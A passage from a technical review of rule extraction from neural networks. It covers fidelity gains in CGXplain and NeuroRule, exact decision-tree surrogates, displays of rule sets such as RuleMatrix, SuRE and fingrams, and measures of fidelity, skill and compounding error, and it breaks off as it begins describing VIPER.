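| Oestrogen-receptor status | 93.0% (22) | 94.7% (48) | 93.7% (4.2) | 94.7% (5.9) |
| Tumour type | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 89.6% (6.8) |

Using the hidden layers raised CGXplain's fidelity by only 1.1 points at most on these tasks, and not at all on XOR, where ECLAIRE's advantage over C5.0 had been largest. C5.0 therefore failed on XOR because it chooses splits one at a time, not because it ignores the hidden layers.

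CGXplain's reduction in rules is much clearer than its gain in fidelity. Hemker and colleagues list nearly identical scores for ECLAIRE to those in the 2021 paper, so the two methods probably explained separately trained networks. On a fifth task, predicting whether borrowers repay home loans, they report 66.5% fidelity and 84.9% accuracy for ECLAIRE. The network was just over 70% accurate and every CGXplain rule set was close to 71% accurate, so ECLAIRE's two figures have probably been swapped. If so, CGXplain's lead in fidelity on that task was about 8 points rather than 26.

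To check alignment, Hemker and colleagues ranked the inputs by their importance in the rules and compared this ranking with those from LIME and SHAP. CGXplain's rankings matched these more closely than ECLAIRE's. But LIME and SHAP also approximate the network, so a match does not prove that the rules and the network use the same inputs. On stability, CGXplain produced identical rules on every run with the same network and data. ECLAIRE's rules can also vary a great deal between splits of the data. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which is unrelated to Lancaster's xDNN, found them 99.5% accurate on one split and about 65% accurate on another.

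Newer methods also aim for short rules. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports an average of 2.7 conditions per rule on the tumour-type task, against 27.8 for CGXplain. However, 27.8 is the number of conditions in CGXplain's whole rule set, or about five per rule. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which extracts rules from networks built with Bernstein polynomials, reached 91.8% fidelity on MAGIC, about the same as CGXplain.

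### NeuroRule: evolved rule sets

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, used evolution to search for rules. The search began with 100 rule sets and ran for 200 generations. In each generation, the algorithm combined rules from pairs of promising sets and made random changes, such as moving a threshold, adding a condition or deleting a rule. It discarded changes that made a rule contradictory or redundant.

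A condition in NeuroRule can compare an input with a threshold or with another input, and can include a multiplier or a power. NeuroRule can express "v > 0.2 × d" as a single condition and so avoid the staircase in the braking example. It cannot do this for a slanted boundary that depends on three or more inputs, because each condition compares at most two. Every rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to the class it supports, and NeuroRule predicts the class with the highest total. A default rule covers the remaining cases.

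The algorithm scores each rule set by its fidelity. A second version also tries to minimise the total number of conditions. It favours a rule set if every other set that does better on one goal does worse on the other. Kodavanti and colleagues report the rule set from each run that has the highest accuracy on ordinary cases.

They tested this on networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, trained on three medical data sets. They trained each network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and used the patients with more extreme measurements to test how well the models cope with shifted data. The next table gives the range of average condition counts over the three splits.

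| Data set | Agreement only | Agreement and conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 39–73 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Heart disease | 75–132 | 5.1–7.0 |
| Diabetes | 101–197 | 5.8–13.9 |

The shorter rule sets were at most 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the longer ones, and were sometimes more accurate. For breast cancer, one or two conditions were often enough.

These results measure accuracy against the true diagnoses. The algorithm calculates fidelity in every generation, but Kodavanti and colleagues do not report it for the finished rules. According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), work on extracting rules from groups of decision trees also compares predictive performance and neglects fidelity.

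The accuracy figures put limits on fidelity. When Kodavanti and colleagues trained the breast-cancer network on the middle 80% of the data, it was 75.9% accurate on the extreme cases, while the rules evolved for agreement alone were 90.9% accurate. The rules can be more accurate than the network only on cases where the two disagree, so they must disagree on at least 90.9 − 75.9 = 15% of the extreme cases, and fidelity is at most 85%. Fidelity would be lowest, at 66.8%, if the rules and the network never misclassified the same patient. On ordinary cases the network made no errors and the rules were 94.7% accurate, so fidelity was also 94.7%.

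Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules generalise better because they capture principles in the data rather than noise. That would make them a good replacement for the network, but not a good explanation of it. The network misclassified 24.1% of the extreme cases and the rules only 9.1%, so the rules could reproduce at most 38% of the network's mistakes. A doctor who used them to find where the network fails would miss most of its failures. Conversely, a linear surrogate in *Faithful to What?* (2025) closely matched a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

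The last experiment assumed that the original training data were no longer available. Kodavanti and colleagues drew random values for each input from its original range, used the network to label the resulting examples, and evolved rules from them. Accuracy usually fell, for example from 89.9% to 82.4% on ordinary breast-cancer cases with the 95% split. The researchers suggest that the network performs poorly in regions where it had little training data, and that the new rules reproduced this. If so, the less accurate rules may describe the network better over the whole range of inputs, but fidelity scores would be needed to show this.

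### Exact surrogates

Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "faithful" if it agrees with the teacher over the whole input space or a chosen part of it, rather than only on a finite set of samples. Anything proved about a faithful surrogate's rules also holds for the teacher in that region.

High fidelity gives a much weaker guarantee. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) shows that if the tree and network disagree on a proportion ε of decisions in a task that lasts H steps, the network's chance of an unsafe event is at most the tree's chance plus H × ε. The tree in that study disagreed with the network on 2.1% of decisions, so for tasks of 48 steps or more, H × ε exceeds 1 and the limit rules nothing out. In simulations, the two models' safety results differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points, but this does not prove that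 the difference will always be so small.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so once we know which sums are positive, the rest of the calculation is linear. The tree can test the units one by one and apply the right linear formula at the end of each path.

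The problem with converting a network directly into a decision tree is the tree's size. M units can be on or off in 2ᴹ combinations, and *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. So the tree produced by the direct conversion in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) grows exponentially with the network.

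Many combinations never occur for any input. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) leave out these impossible branches in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*. The size of their tree then grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. This helps when there are few inputs. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer divides the input plane with one line. A hundred lines create at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. But with 27 inputs, as in the highway network, a hundred ReLU units could create about 3 × 10²⁴ regions in the first layer alone.

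Chang and colleagues tested their trees on two small control tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole. Formally verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on the first task and twice as fast on the second. They intended the trees for verification, with the network still in control. The trees are not easy to read because each test is a slanted condition that can involve every input.

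Checking an existing rule set is also hard. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a set of rules always holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This means a counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case. The result applies to ordinary crisp rules, slanted rules and M-of-N rules. Even if every rule is correct, the set can leave some inputs uncovered, so a full check must also test for gaps.

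Similar limits apply when the teacher is a group of decision trees. Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again trees", an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with exactly the same predictions as the group. Even deciding whether a given tree matches the group is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring an exact match only in regions that contain data or plausible inputs, which makes the task smaller but does not guarantee a match elsewhere.

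Another approach is to design the network to translate easily into rules. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), a network whose units all meet certain conditions is identical to a logical formula. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) extracts formulas from specially built networks and proves that each formula matches its network on every input in a declared range. Neither method can explain an ordinary network already in use.

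## How are the rules drawn, and do the pictures help?

Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026) point out in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* that people can struggle to understand rule-based models, despite the models' reputation for being easy to interpret. Drawing the rules is one remedy. In a controlled experiment with about 300 people, participants answered questions much faster when every input had its own column. There is much less evidence that pictures help people understand the network behind the rules.

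### Pictures of the highway rules

Soares and colleagues drew their highway rules as curves, road scenes, Voronoi cells and a timeline.

"Explaining Deep Learning Models with Rule-Based Approximations and Visualisation" draws the rule for "change left and brake" as seven trapezoids, one for each input, joined with AND. Each trapezoid is a membership function that rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. Values under the level part fit the rule fully, and values under the slopes fit it partly. An engineer can read from the drawing which distances or speeds suit the manoeuvre.

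However, the trapezoids cannot match the prototype rules exactly. A prototype rule measures distance over all seven inputs together, so a large difference on one input leaves less room for differences on the others. The trapezoids give each input a separate range, so all seven can reach their limits at once. With two inputs, the points within a given distance of a prototype form a disc that fills 79% of the square around it, but with seven inputs they fill less than 4% of the equivalent box. Soares and colleagues do not explain how they derived the trapezoids, or report how often rules made from them would agree with the network.

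The rule for "maintain" is drawn as road scenes joined with OR. Solid cars mark the limits of a MegaCloud, faded cars mark its soft edges, and numbers give the speeds. A reader can see what kind of traffic the rule applies to, because distances on the road appear as distances on the page. But the rule has 13 MegaClouds, so a complete drawing needs 13 scenes.

The Voronoi diagram shows on a flat chart how neighbouring cells merge into MegaClouds. It cannot show the real cells, which have seven dimensions.

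The timeline plots the chosen action against time, with a red ellipse where the rules gave a different action from the network. This helps an engineer judge how serious a disagreement is. A disagreement just as the network starts to accelerate may only be a short delay, while one in the middle of a hard brake is more worrying. The timeline does not show what would have happened if the rules had controlled the vehicle.

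### Curves, bars and regions

Membership curves show what the words in a fuzzy rule mean. For the two fuzzy braking rules, a chart of the gap would have a falling line for "short" and a rising line for "long", so a reader could look up how well each word fits any gap.

Activation bars show which rules are responsible for one decision, with each bar as long as its rule's firing strength. At a gap of 10 m, the two fuzzy braking rules lead to braking at closing speeds of both 6 m/s and 3 m/s, but the bars would show that the two rules' strengths are much closer at 3 m/s. The bars need to show the strengths themselves, not each rule's share of the total, because a rule can have nearly all of the total while barely firing, as the brake rule did in the earlier example of a car closing at 40 m/s.

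With only two inputs, a region plot can show every decision by colouring each point with the resulting class. It also shows boundaries that are hard to guess from the rules' wording. The two fuzzy braking rules contain no ratio, but their region plot has a straight diagonal edge at v = 0.2d. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) contains a similar plot, in which three single-condition fuzzy rules produce the same regions as six crisp rules.

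### RuleMatrix: one column per input

Rules are hard to compare in a text list because the same input can come first in one rule and last in the next. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) puts the rules in a grid with one row per rule and one column per input. Each condition appears as a small histogram of the data for that input, with a grey box over the range the rule allows, so a reader can see how narrow the condition is and how many cases satisfy it. A coloured number at the end of each row gives the predicted class and its probability.

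These rules form an ordered list, in which each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has matched. To show this, a stream of cases runs down the left of the grid, and a branch leaves it at each rule. A wider branch means that the rule handles more cases.

Other marks show fidelity and accuracy separately. A dial shows each rule's fidelity on the cases it covers, coloured green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%. A bar shows the network's predictions for the same cases, with stripes marking those that differ from the true labels.

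Ming and colleagues used the display to look for weaknesses in a network that predicts diabetes. They extracted 22 rules with 91% fidelity, then filtered the training data to patients without clear signs either way, such as those over 32 with mid-range blood glucose. The network was 79% accurate on the whole training set but only 56% accurate on these 62 patients. Retraining with 31 added examples resampled from this group raised average test accuracy from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more correct predictions on a test set of 192 patients. Ming and colleagues do not report whether resampling other patients would have helped as much.

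They also tested the display on nine people, who had a 20-minute introduction and then answered questions about 20 rules extracted from a network. The participants got 120 of 126 answers right. When they matched a drawn rule to a written one, their only mistakes came from misreading the text, for example taking "x < 29" for "29 < x". The study didn't compare the grid with any other display, so it shows that people can read the grid but not that the grid is better than a list. It also didn't test large rule sets, and Ming and colleagues say they have only checked readability for fewer than 60 rules and 20 inputs.

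### What makes rules quicker to read

In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) wrote that they knew of no controlled experiment on RuleMatrix or the MegaCloud pictures. They tested neither, but did test two general design choices: giving each input its own column, and replacing written conditions with graphics.

Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people online and analysed the results of 303. Each person saw the same 18 rules in one of four forms: an ordinary text list, text in columns, graphics in columns, or text and graphics together in columns. The graphics were rows of small cells, with a filled cell for each value the condition allows. The rules came from diabetes data. In a pilot study, people had answered from what they already knew about diabetes, so the researchers renamed the inputs after minerals and replaced diabetes with an invented disease.

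Some questions asked which outcome the rules most often predict for a person with certain values. Others asked which values are most common among the rules for a certain outcome. People using the text list took about 40 seconds per question. The next table compares the other displays with that list.

| Display | Seconds saved, finding the outcome | Change in accuracy | Seconds saved, finding the values | Change in accuracy |
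|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in columns | 18.4 | +3 points | 7.4 | 0 |
| Graphics in columns | 19.4 | +2 points | 11.5 | −2 points |
| Both in columns | 18.6 | +2 points | 9.9 | +1 point |

Most of the time saved came from arranging the rules in columns. Plain text in columns saved 95% as much time as graphics in columns on questions about the outcome, and 65% as much on questions about values. Printing a rule set as a table could therefore give readers much of the improvement. Road scenes may help for the same reason, since the car ahead on the left always appears in the same place.

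The experiment is less informative about fuzzy rules. Its conditions used a few ordered values, such as low, medium and high, and each value either satisfied a condition or did not, so participants never had to judge partial membership. Yuan and colleagues also caution that they measured how well people read rules, not how well people understood the model the rules describe.

### SuRE: columns combined with a tree

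*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) presents SuRE, a display built specifically for surrogates. It arranges rules as a tree but keeps one column for each input. Each node represents a rule. Its row shows how many conditions the rule has, its column shows which input the last condition uses, and lines link it to the earlier conditions. Larger nodes cover more cases, colours show the mix of classes, and shading marks cases that the original model gets wrong. A reader can follow a line downwards to see how each added condition changes the mix.

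Users can set a minimum fidelity for the rules, but in Yuan and colleagues' tests, the share of cases that the rules covered fell sharply on every data set as this minimum approached 90%. At such high settings, the display shows only the parts of the model's behaviour that short rules describe well.

Yuan and colleagues first checked whether people could read the tree. They asked 24 student volunteers with some experience of machine learning ten questions each about a model that predicts loan defaults, and 233 of the 240 answers were correct. Like the RuleMatrix study, this one did not compare the display with another.

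Next, seven practitioners at a bank explored the loan model while thinking aloud, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. They almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, although SuRE also showed longer rules. If this is typical, the highway rules, with seven inputs each, are too long for a reader to follow, however good the drawing is.

The practitioners also kept switching between the tree and two text versions of the same rules. They used the plain list to check complete rules, the indented list to find rules that start with the same condition, and the tree to compare different values of one input. Yuan and colleagues had expected each person to settle on a favourite.

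The researchers sorted 53 of the practitioners' questions into types. Six asked what would happen if a threshold changed, and these could not be answered with SuRE. When the rules are a surrogate for a network, the most direct way to answer such a question is to run the network on the altered input. RuleMatrix partly supports this by letting users enter a new case and see both the network's prediction and the rule that applies.

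### Fingrams: which fuzzy rules fire together

Several fuzzy rules usually fire at once, and their combined effect is hard to see in a grid or a tree. Pancho, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *FINGRAMS*, draw each rule as a circle and link the rules that fire together. The size of a circle shows how many examples its rule covers, and the rings around it show how many conditions the rule has. Green links connect rules for the same class, and red links connect rules for different classes. The strength of a link is

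m = n₁₂ / √(n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples for which each rule fires, and n₁₂ is the number for which both do. A rule counts as firing if its strength is above 0.1. For example, if the brake rule fires in 80 recorded situations, the maintain rule in 45 and both in 30, the link has a strength of 30 / √3,600 = 0.5.

Drawing every link soon produces a tangle, as Pancho and colleagues show with 24 rules for classifying wines. They use the Pathfinder algorithm to keep only the most important links. The layout tends to put rules that fire often near the centre.

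Pancho and colleagues demonstrated the method on nine rules that identify iris flowers from two measurements. One rule, for average length and average width, fires for 95% of the flowers and has red links to six of the other eight rules. Merging similar rules reduced the nine to five without changing the error rate of 32%. They then used the fingram to remove another rule, and the error rate fell to 31.3%, a difference of one flower out of 150. They tested the rules on the same flowers they had used to build them. The example shows that a fingram can help shorten a rule set, but it doesn't show that the shorter set predicts better.

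A red link does not always indicate a fault. The two fuzzy braking rules conflict whenever they both fire, and this competition puts the boundary in the right place. The worrying cases are near ties, where a small change in the input would change the decision. Fingrams do not distinguish near ties from cases where one rule is clearly stronger, because firing strengths of 0.9 and 0.11 add as much to a link as strengths of 0.45 and 0.44.

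### Too many inputs for a flat picture

Region plots work well for rules with up to two inputs. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) draws rules for tasks within this limit and for tasks with more inputs. Each rule is a linear formula that applies within one Voronoi cell.

In the simplest task, an agent crosses a square to reach one corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. The only inputs are its two coordinates. An arrow at each point shows the direction and length of the next step, so a reader can compare the network's whole policy with that of the rules. In one three-cell version, the cells meet inside the pit. The agent moves anticlockwise around the pit under the two upper rules and clockwise under the lower one.

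Another task has a car that must roll backwards up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. Deproost and colleagues plot position against velocity, use colour for the force and add a line for one complete trip. The line makes it possible to follow the rules through time. In the middle cell, the force is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567,

where x is the position and v the velocity. At x = −0.573, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it left. When it returns through the same point at a velocity of 0.02, it gets +0.29, which pushes it right. A single rule therefore starts the run-up and later helps the car towards the goal.

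Deproost and colleagues plotted only two of the simulated lunar lander's eight inputs, horizontal and vertical position. They found small cells clustered around the starting height and the ground, and concluded that landing requires more complex control. That is plausible, but the lander's speed and tilt also change near the ground, and the chart omits both.

For a two-legged walking robot, Deproost and colleagues plotted the vertical and horizontal speed of its body. The cells again form clusters, but this time the researchers say the reason is difficult to infer, because 22 other variables could also be responsible.

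A flat chart can even suggest the wrong action. Suppose the braking rules also include road wetness, from 0 for dry to 1 for soaked, with the gap and closing speed rescaled as before. A "maintain" prototype is at (0.4, 0.3, 0) and a "brake" prototype is at (0.5, 0.4, 1). On a chart of gap and closing speed, a car at (0.4, 0.3, 0.9) lies on the "maintain" prototype. With wetness included, the car is 0.9 from "maintain" and 0.17 from "brake", so the rules output "brake".

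One way around this is to hold all but two inputs fixed and draw a slice. Each slice is correct for those fixed values, but there are too many slices. Seven inputs form 21 pairs, and trying just three values for each of the other five inputs gives 243 slices per pair, or 5,103 in total. The walking robot's 24 inputs form 276 pairs, and each pair would need many slices to cover different values of the other 22 inputs.

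Another approach is to limit the number of conditions in each rule. Pancho and colleagues describe earlier work by Ishibuchi that allowed only two, so that each rule would fit on a two-dimensional chart. They warn that this can reduce accuracy on complex problems. The limit does suit readers like the bank's practitioners, who rarely considered more than two conditions.

Some tools instead draw a map of the rules, with similar rules close together. *VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2022) does this for rules from groups of decision trees. It describes each rule by the lowest and highest value the rule allows for each input, giving 14 numbers for seven inputs, and then reduces these to a position on the page. Such maps help people find groups of similar rules, but nearby rules may not fire for the same cases. When Pancho and colleagues drew their wine rules with an earlier mapping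 method, it linked as neighbours two rules that never fired for the same wine.

Grids such as RuleMatrix avoid the problem for ordinary crisp rules because each input has its own column. Prototype rules do not fit a grid because they have no separate range for each input. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their cells may be too complex to give any insight, and leave a better description of them to future work.

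### Coverage, errors and conflicts

A reader also needs to know how many cases each rule covers and which cases no rule covers. *Enhancing Fingrams to deal with precise fuzzy systems* adds a display of examples that no rule covers and a detailed view of the rules behind a single decision. The display of uncovered examples could reveal gaps like those between the triangular rules in the lunar-lander example, if the data include situations that fall into them.

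Displays often hide rules that cover few cases, which can be dangerous. In one RuleMatrix example, Ming and colleagues hid rules that applied to less than 1.4% of the data. On the highway data, that setting would hide both actions that combine a lane change with braking. Pancho and colleagues give the example of a nuclear reactor, where a rule for a rare fault may be vital even though it sits at the edge of the picture. *RuleExplorer* (2024), a display for large groups of decision trees, keeps rare rules available by first showing a selection of representative rules and letting users zoom in on the rest. Bars show each rule's accuracy, how many cases it covers and how much it differs from other rules, so users can spot an unusual rule even if it covers few cases.

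The display should show each rule's fidelity beside it, because an overall score can hide local errors, as it did with the MegaCloud rules and hard braking. Colour scales need care, since RuleMatrix would show those rules' 81.5% agreement on hard braking in green. The display should also give the number of cases behind each score, because scores based on few cases are unreliable. Soares and colleagues also drew a confusion matrix for their prototype rules, a grid that shows which action the rules chose for each action the network chose. It distinguishes cases where the rules replaced a hard brake with an ordinary brake from cases where they replaced it with "maintain".

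Conflicts are the hardest to display, because a fingram shows only those that occur in the examples used to build it. A fingram of the box-finding robot's recorded runs would show no link between the two conflicting FuzRED rules, because the robot almost certainly never met a situation where both applied. To show the conflict, someone would have to add invented situations in which the robot is looking for the blue box and can also see the red one, then run the network on them to see what it would do.

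## How is a rule set checked against the network?

The basic check is to run the network and the rules on the same inputs and compare their outputs. The score depends on which inputs are tested and how the outputs are compared. Rules for an agent that drives, lands or walks also need a closed-loop test, in which the rules control the agent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, found that finer rules for a simulated lunar lander agreed with the network more often on recorded situations, but still crashed the lander almost every time.

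### Three formulas for fidelity

The simplest measure is label agreement:

agreement = (number of test inputs on which both models give the same answer) / (number of test inputs).

*ReShap* (2026) uses this formula for reinforcement-learning agents, where the answer is the chosen action. Label agreement does not measure confidence. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) gives the example of a network that assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 to two cases. Both get the same label, so a surrogate that assigns 0.99 to both gets a perfect score.

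Squared probability difference does take confidence into account. If f is the network's probability and g the surrogate's, then for N test inputs it is

D = [(g₁ − f₁)² + (g₂ − f₂)² + … + (g_N − f_N)²] / N.

The squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities does not show whether their decisions match. If the network gives braking a probability of 0.51 and the surrogate gives it 0.49, the squared difference is just 0.0004, but only the network would brake. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51, the squared difference is 0.23, although both would brake.

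Burger relates D to the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the network gives an event a probability of 0.9, the surrogate gives it 0.7, and the network is correct. The network's expected score is then 0.09 and the surrogate's is 0.13. The difference, 0.04, equals (0.9 − 0.7)². So D is how much the expected Brier score rises when the surrogate's probabilities replace the network's, if the network's are correct.

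For outputs such as thrust or deceleration, researchers often report R²:

R² = 1 − D / V,

where D is now the mean squared difference between the two outputs and V is the variance of the network's outputs on the test inputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always gives the network's average output scores 0. R² hides the size of the errors in physical units. A surrogate with a typical error of 0.1 m/s² scores 0.99 on a busy road where the network's commands have a standard deviation of 1 m/s², but 0 on a quiet road where they have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s².

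R² also differs from correlation, although *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* describes its R² as a correlation score. If a surrogate always applies half the network's force, and the network's forces average zero, the correlation is 1 but R² is 0.75.

### The choice of test inputs

All three measures are averages, so they mostly describe the regions with the most test inputs. Burger demonstrated this with a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each point, Burger generated 3,000 random variations, fitted a simple logistic model to the network's outputs and tested it on another 4,500 variations.

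| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The overall figure is half the figure near the points the models were supposed to explain. Fitting the models to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference. At the explained points themselves, the two models' probabilities differed by 0.19 on average.

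The problem gets worse with more inputs, because fewer random variations stay close to the starting point. Burger's example has two inputs, but with seven and the same kind of noise, fewer than two variations in a million would fall within a distance of 0.3. An overall average would then contain almost no information about the immediate surroundings.

Some test inputs may also be impossible. In a second experiment, Burger varied five numbers from US census records: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Adding independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to each number broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of the generated records. Most of these records had a negative gain or loss, which is impossible. For the many people with no gains or losses, the noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one becomes negative in three-quarters of cases.

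Preserving the correlations between the inputs did not help, as 73.2% of the resulting records were impossible. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records broke no constraints. Preserving correlations did, however, make unusual combinations of values less common. A tumour's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, and independent noise produced unusual pairs of these measurements 66% of the time, compared with 12% when Burger preserved the correlation.

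A surrogate's fidelity score can rise or fall because of inputs that would never occur in practice, including some that TREPAN and NeuroRule generate. Generated inputs are still useful for finding out how a network reacts to unusual situations. Burger recommends stating which inputs a fidelity score is meant to cover and reporting the share of impossible inputs separately.

### Skill against a simple reference

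A high score means little if a trivial model scores nearly as well. Burger compares the surrogate's squared difference with that of a reference model, and calls the result Target-Model Skill:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's D) / (reference's D).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. R² is the special case in which the reference always gives the network's average output. In the crescent experiment, the reference always gave the network's average probability around each explained point. The logistic models had a skill of 0.74 overall but only 0.26 near those points.

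The same formula works for labels, with the share of disagreements in place of D. For the highway network, the obvious reference is to predict "maintain" every time. This would match 217,494 of the 256,960 samples, or 84.6%, and disagree on 15.4%. The prototype rules disagree on 1.06%, so their skill is 1 − 1.06/15.4, or 0.93. The next table uses Soares and colleagues' agreement figures, including those for two older classification methods they also tested.

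| Model | Agreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype rules | 98.94% | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 98.31% | 0.89 |
| MegaCloud rules | 97.88% | 0.86 |
| Decision tree | 97.02% | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 87.08% | 0.16 |
| Discriminant analysis | 85.43% | 0.05 |

The last two models have fairly high agreement but capture very little of when the network does anything other than maintain speed. Skill also separates the better models more clearly than agreement does. The decision tree is less than two points behind the prototype rules on agreement, but it disagrees with the network almost three times as often.

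Skill depends as much on the choice of reference as on the test inputs. Traffic changes slowly, so "repeat the network's last action" would probably agree with the network far more often than "always maintain". If so, using it as the reference would lower every skill in the table, but by an unknown amount, because Soares and colleagues do not report how often the action changes from one second to the next.

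### Rare classes, gaps and long rule lists

Skill can still hide failures on rare actions, so researchers also calculate agreement for each class, which they can do in several ways. Soares and colleagues' accuracy formula counts a sample as correct if neither model chooses the action being scored. A model that never chose "change right and brake" would therefore score 99.96% for that action, because only 102 samples contain it. But they report 0% for several competing models on this action, so they must have used a different calculation, probably the share of the network's choices that each model matched.

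That share is also incomplete, because it doesn't count false alarms, where the rules brake hard and the network does not. A fifth of the highway data contains about 906 hard brakes, and the MegaCloud rules would match about 738 of them. If the rules also braked hard in 1% of the other 50,500 or so samples, they would add about 505 false alarms. The network would then have braked hard in only 59% of the cases where the rules did. A confusion matrix shows both the missed hard brakes and the false alarms.

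Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies, and it affects how a fidelity score should be read. Suppose a rule set covers 80% of inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of those. If a default answer handles the rest and agrees on 60% of them, overall fidelity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Reporting only the 95% would make the rules look better than they are. The default accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points of disagreement, which the 88% alone would not show.

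Researchers can often raise fidelity by adding rules, so they should report the size of the rule set with the fidelity score. Garrido-Merchán divided each input into 2 to 12 intervals and extracted a list of crisp rules for each number of intervals. For balancing a pole on a cart, the list grew from nine rules to about 120, and agreement with the network passed 95%. For the lunar lander, the list grew from about 20 rules to about 300, but agreement levelled off near 78%.

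### Refitting and near-copies

A rule set is stable if refitting it produces the same rules. Burger tested the stability of local linear surrogates of a random forest, using LIME's fitting procedure on 250 census records. Drawing a second sample from the same pool of similar records changed the most important input in 8% of cases, while the mean squared difference, which measures fidelity, stayed at 0.0064. Shuffling the values of every input between records changed it in 20% of cases, but the squared difference rose only to 0.0066, so the fidelity scores barely reflected the changes in the explanations.

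If two rule sets each agree with the network on 98% of the same test inputs, they must agree with each other on at least 96%, but they may reach those answers through different conditions. A stability test therefore has to compare the conditions as well as the answers.

Near-copies of test inputs in the training data can also inflate fidelity, and may have inflated the highway scores. If a researcher randomly assigns each second of driving to a training set (80%) or a test set (20%), there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the second just before or just after a given test second is in the training set. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other prevents this.

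One of Soares and colleagues' results suggests that near-copies had a limited effect on the highway scores. The k-nearest-neighbours method stores every training sample, so it should gain the most from near-copies, but it reached only 95.2% agreement, less than the decision tree. However, it may have run on unscaled inputs, which would have made it worse at finding near-copies.

### Small errors that compound

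Even a perfectly split test set contains only situations that the network reached. Once the rules control the task, each mistake changes the situations that follow. If the rules apply the brakes a second late, the car ends up closer to the one in front than the network would have allowed. The recorded data may contain few situations like this, so the rules are more likely to make another mistake, which brings the car closer still. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this as a compounding of errors.

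Suppose a task lasts H steps and earns up to one point per step, and the rules disagree with the network on a proportion ε of the states that the network visits. The chance of any disagreement during the task is at most ε × H. In the worst case the first one ruins all the remaining steps, which costs up to H points, so the expected loss is at most ε × H × H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result, up to a constant factor, as

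expected loss ≤ min(H, εH²).

It also proves that no algorithm can improve on the H² in the worst case without further assumptions, even if it can query the teacher during the task.

The Ford network's training drives lasted up to 200 decisions. At 1.06% disagreement, εH² is 424, more than the 200 points available, so the formula provides no guarantee. It is informative only when disagreement is below 1/H, which is 0.5% here. If disagreements were independent, about 12% of 200-decision drives would contain none.

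In Garrido-Merchán's experiments, the damage depended heavily on the task. The lander's network scored 221 points on average. Rules fitted once to its recorded decisions scored between −467 and −240, depending on how finely the rules divided the inputs. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, rules fitted in the same way did nearly as well as rules trained to cope with their own mistakes. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to the task being self-correcting, since the swing can recover from a badly timed push, losing only a little time.

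The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which the 2010 paper introduced. The researcher runs the surrogate, records the action the teacher would have taken in each state the surrogate reached, adds those state-action pairs to the training data and fits the surrogate again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. With DAgger, Garrido-Merchán's lander rules scored −201 points at the coarsest setting and 155 at the finest, which was still well below the network's score.

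### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some are harmless and others fatal. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also uses the teacher's Q-values, its estimates of future reward. The algorithm works as follows:

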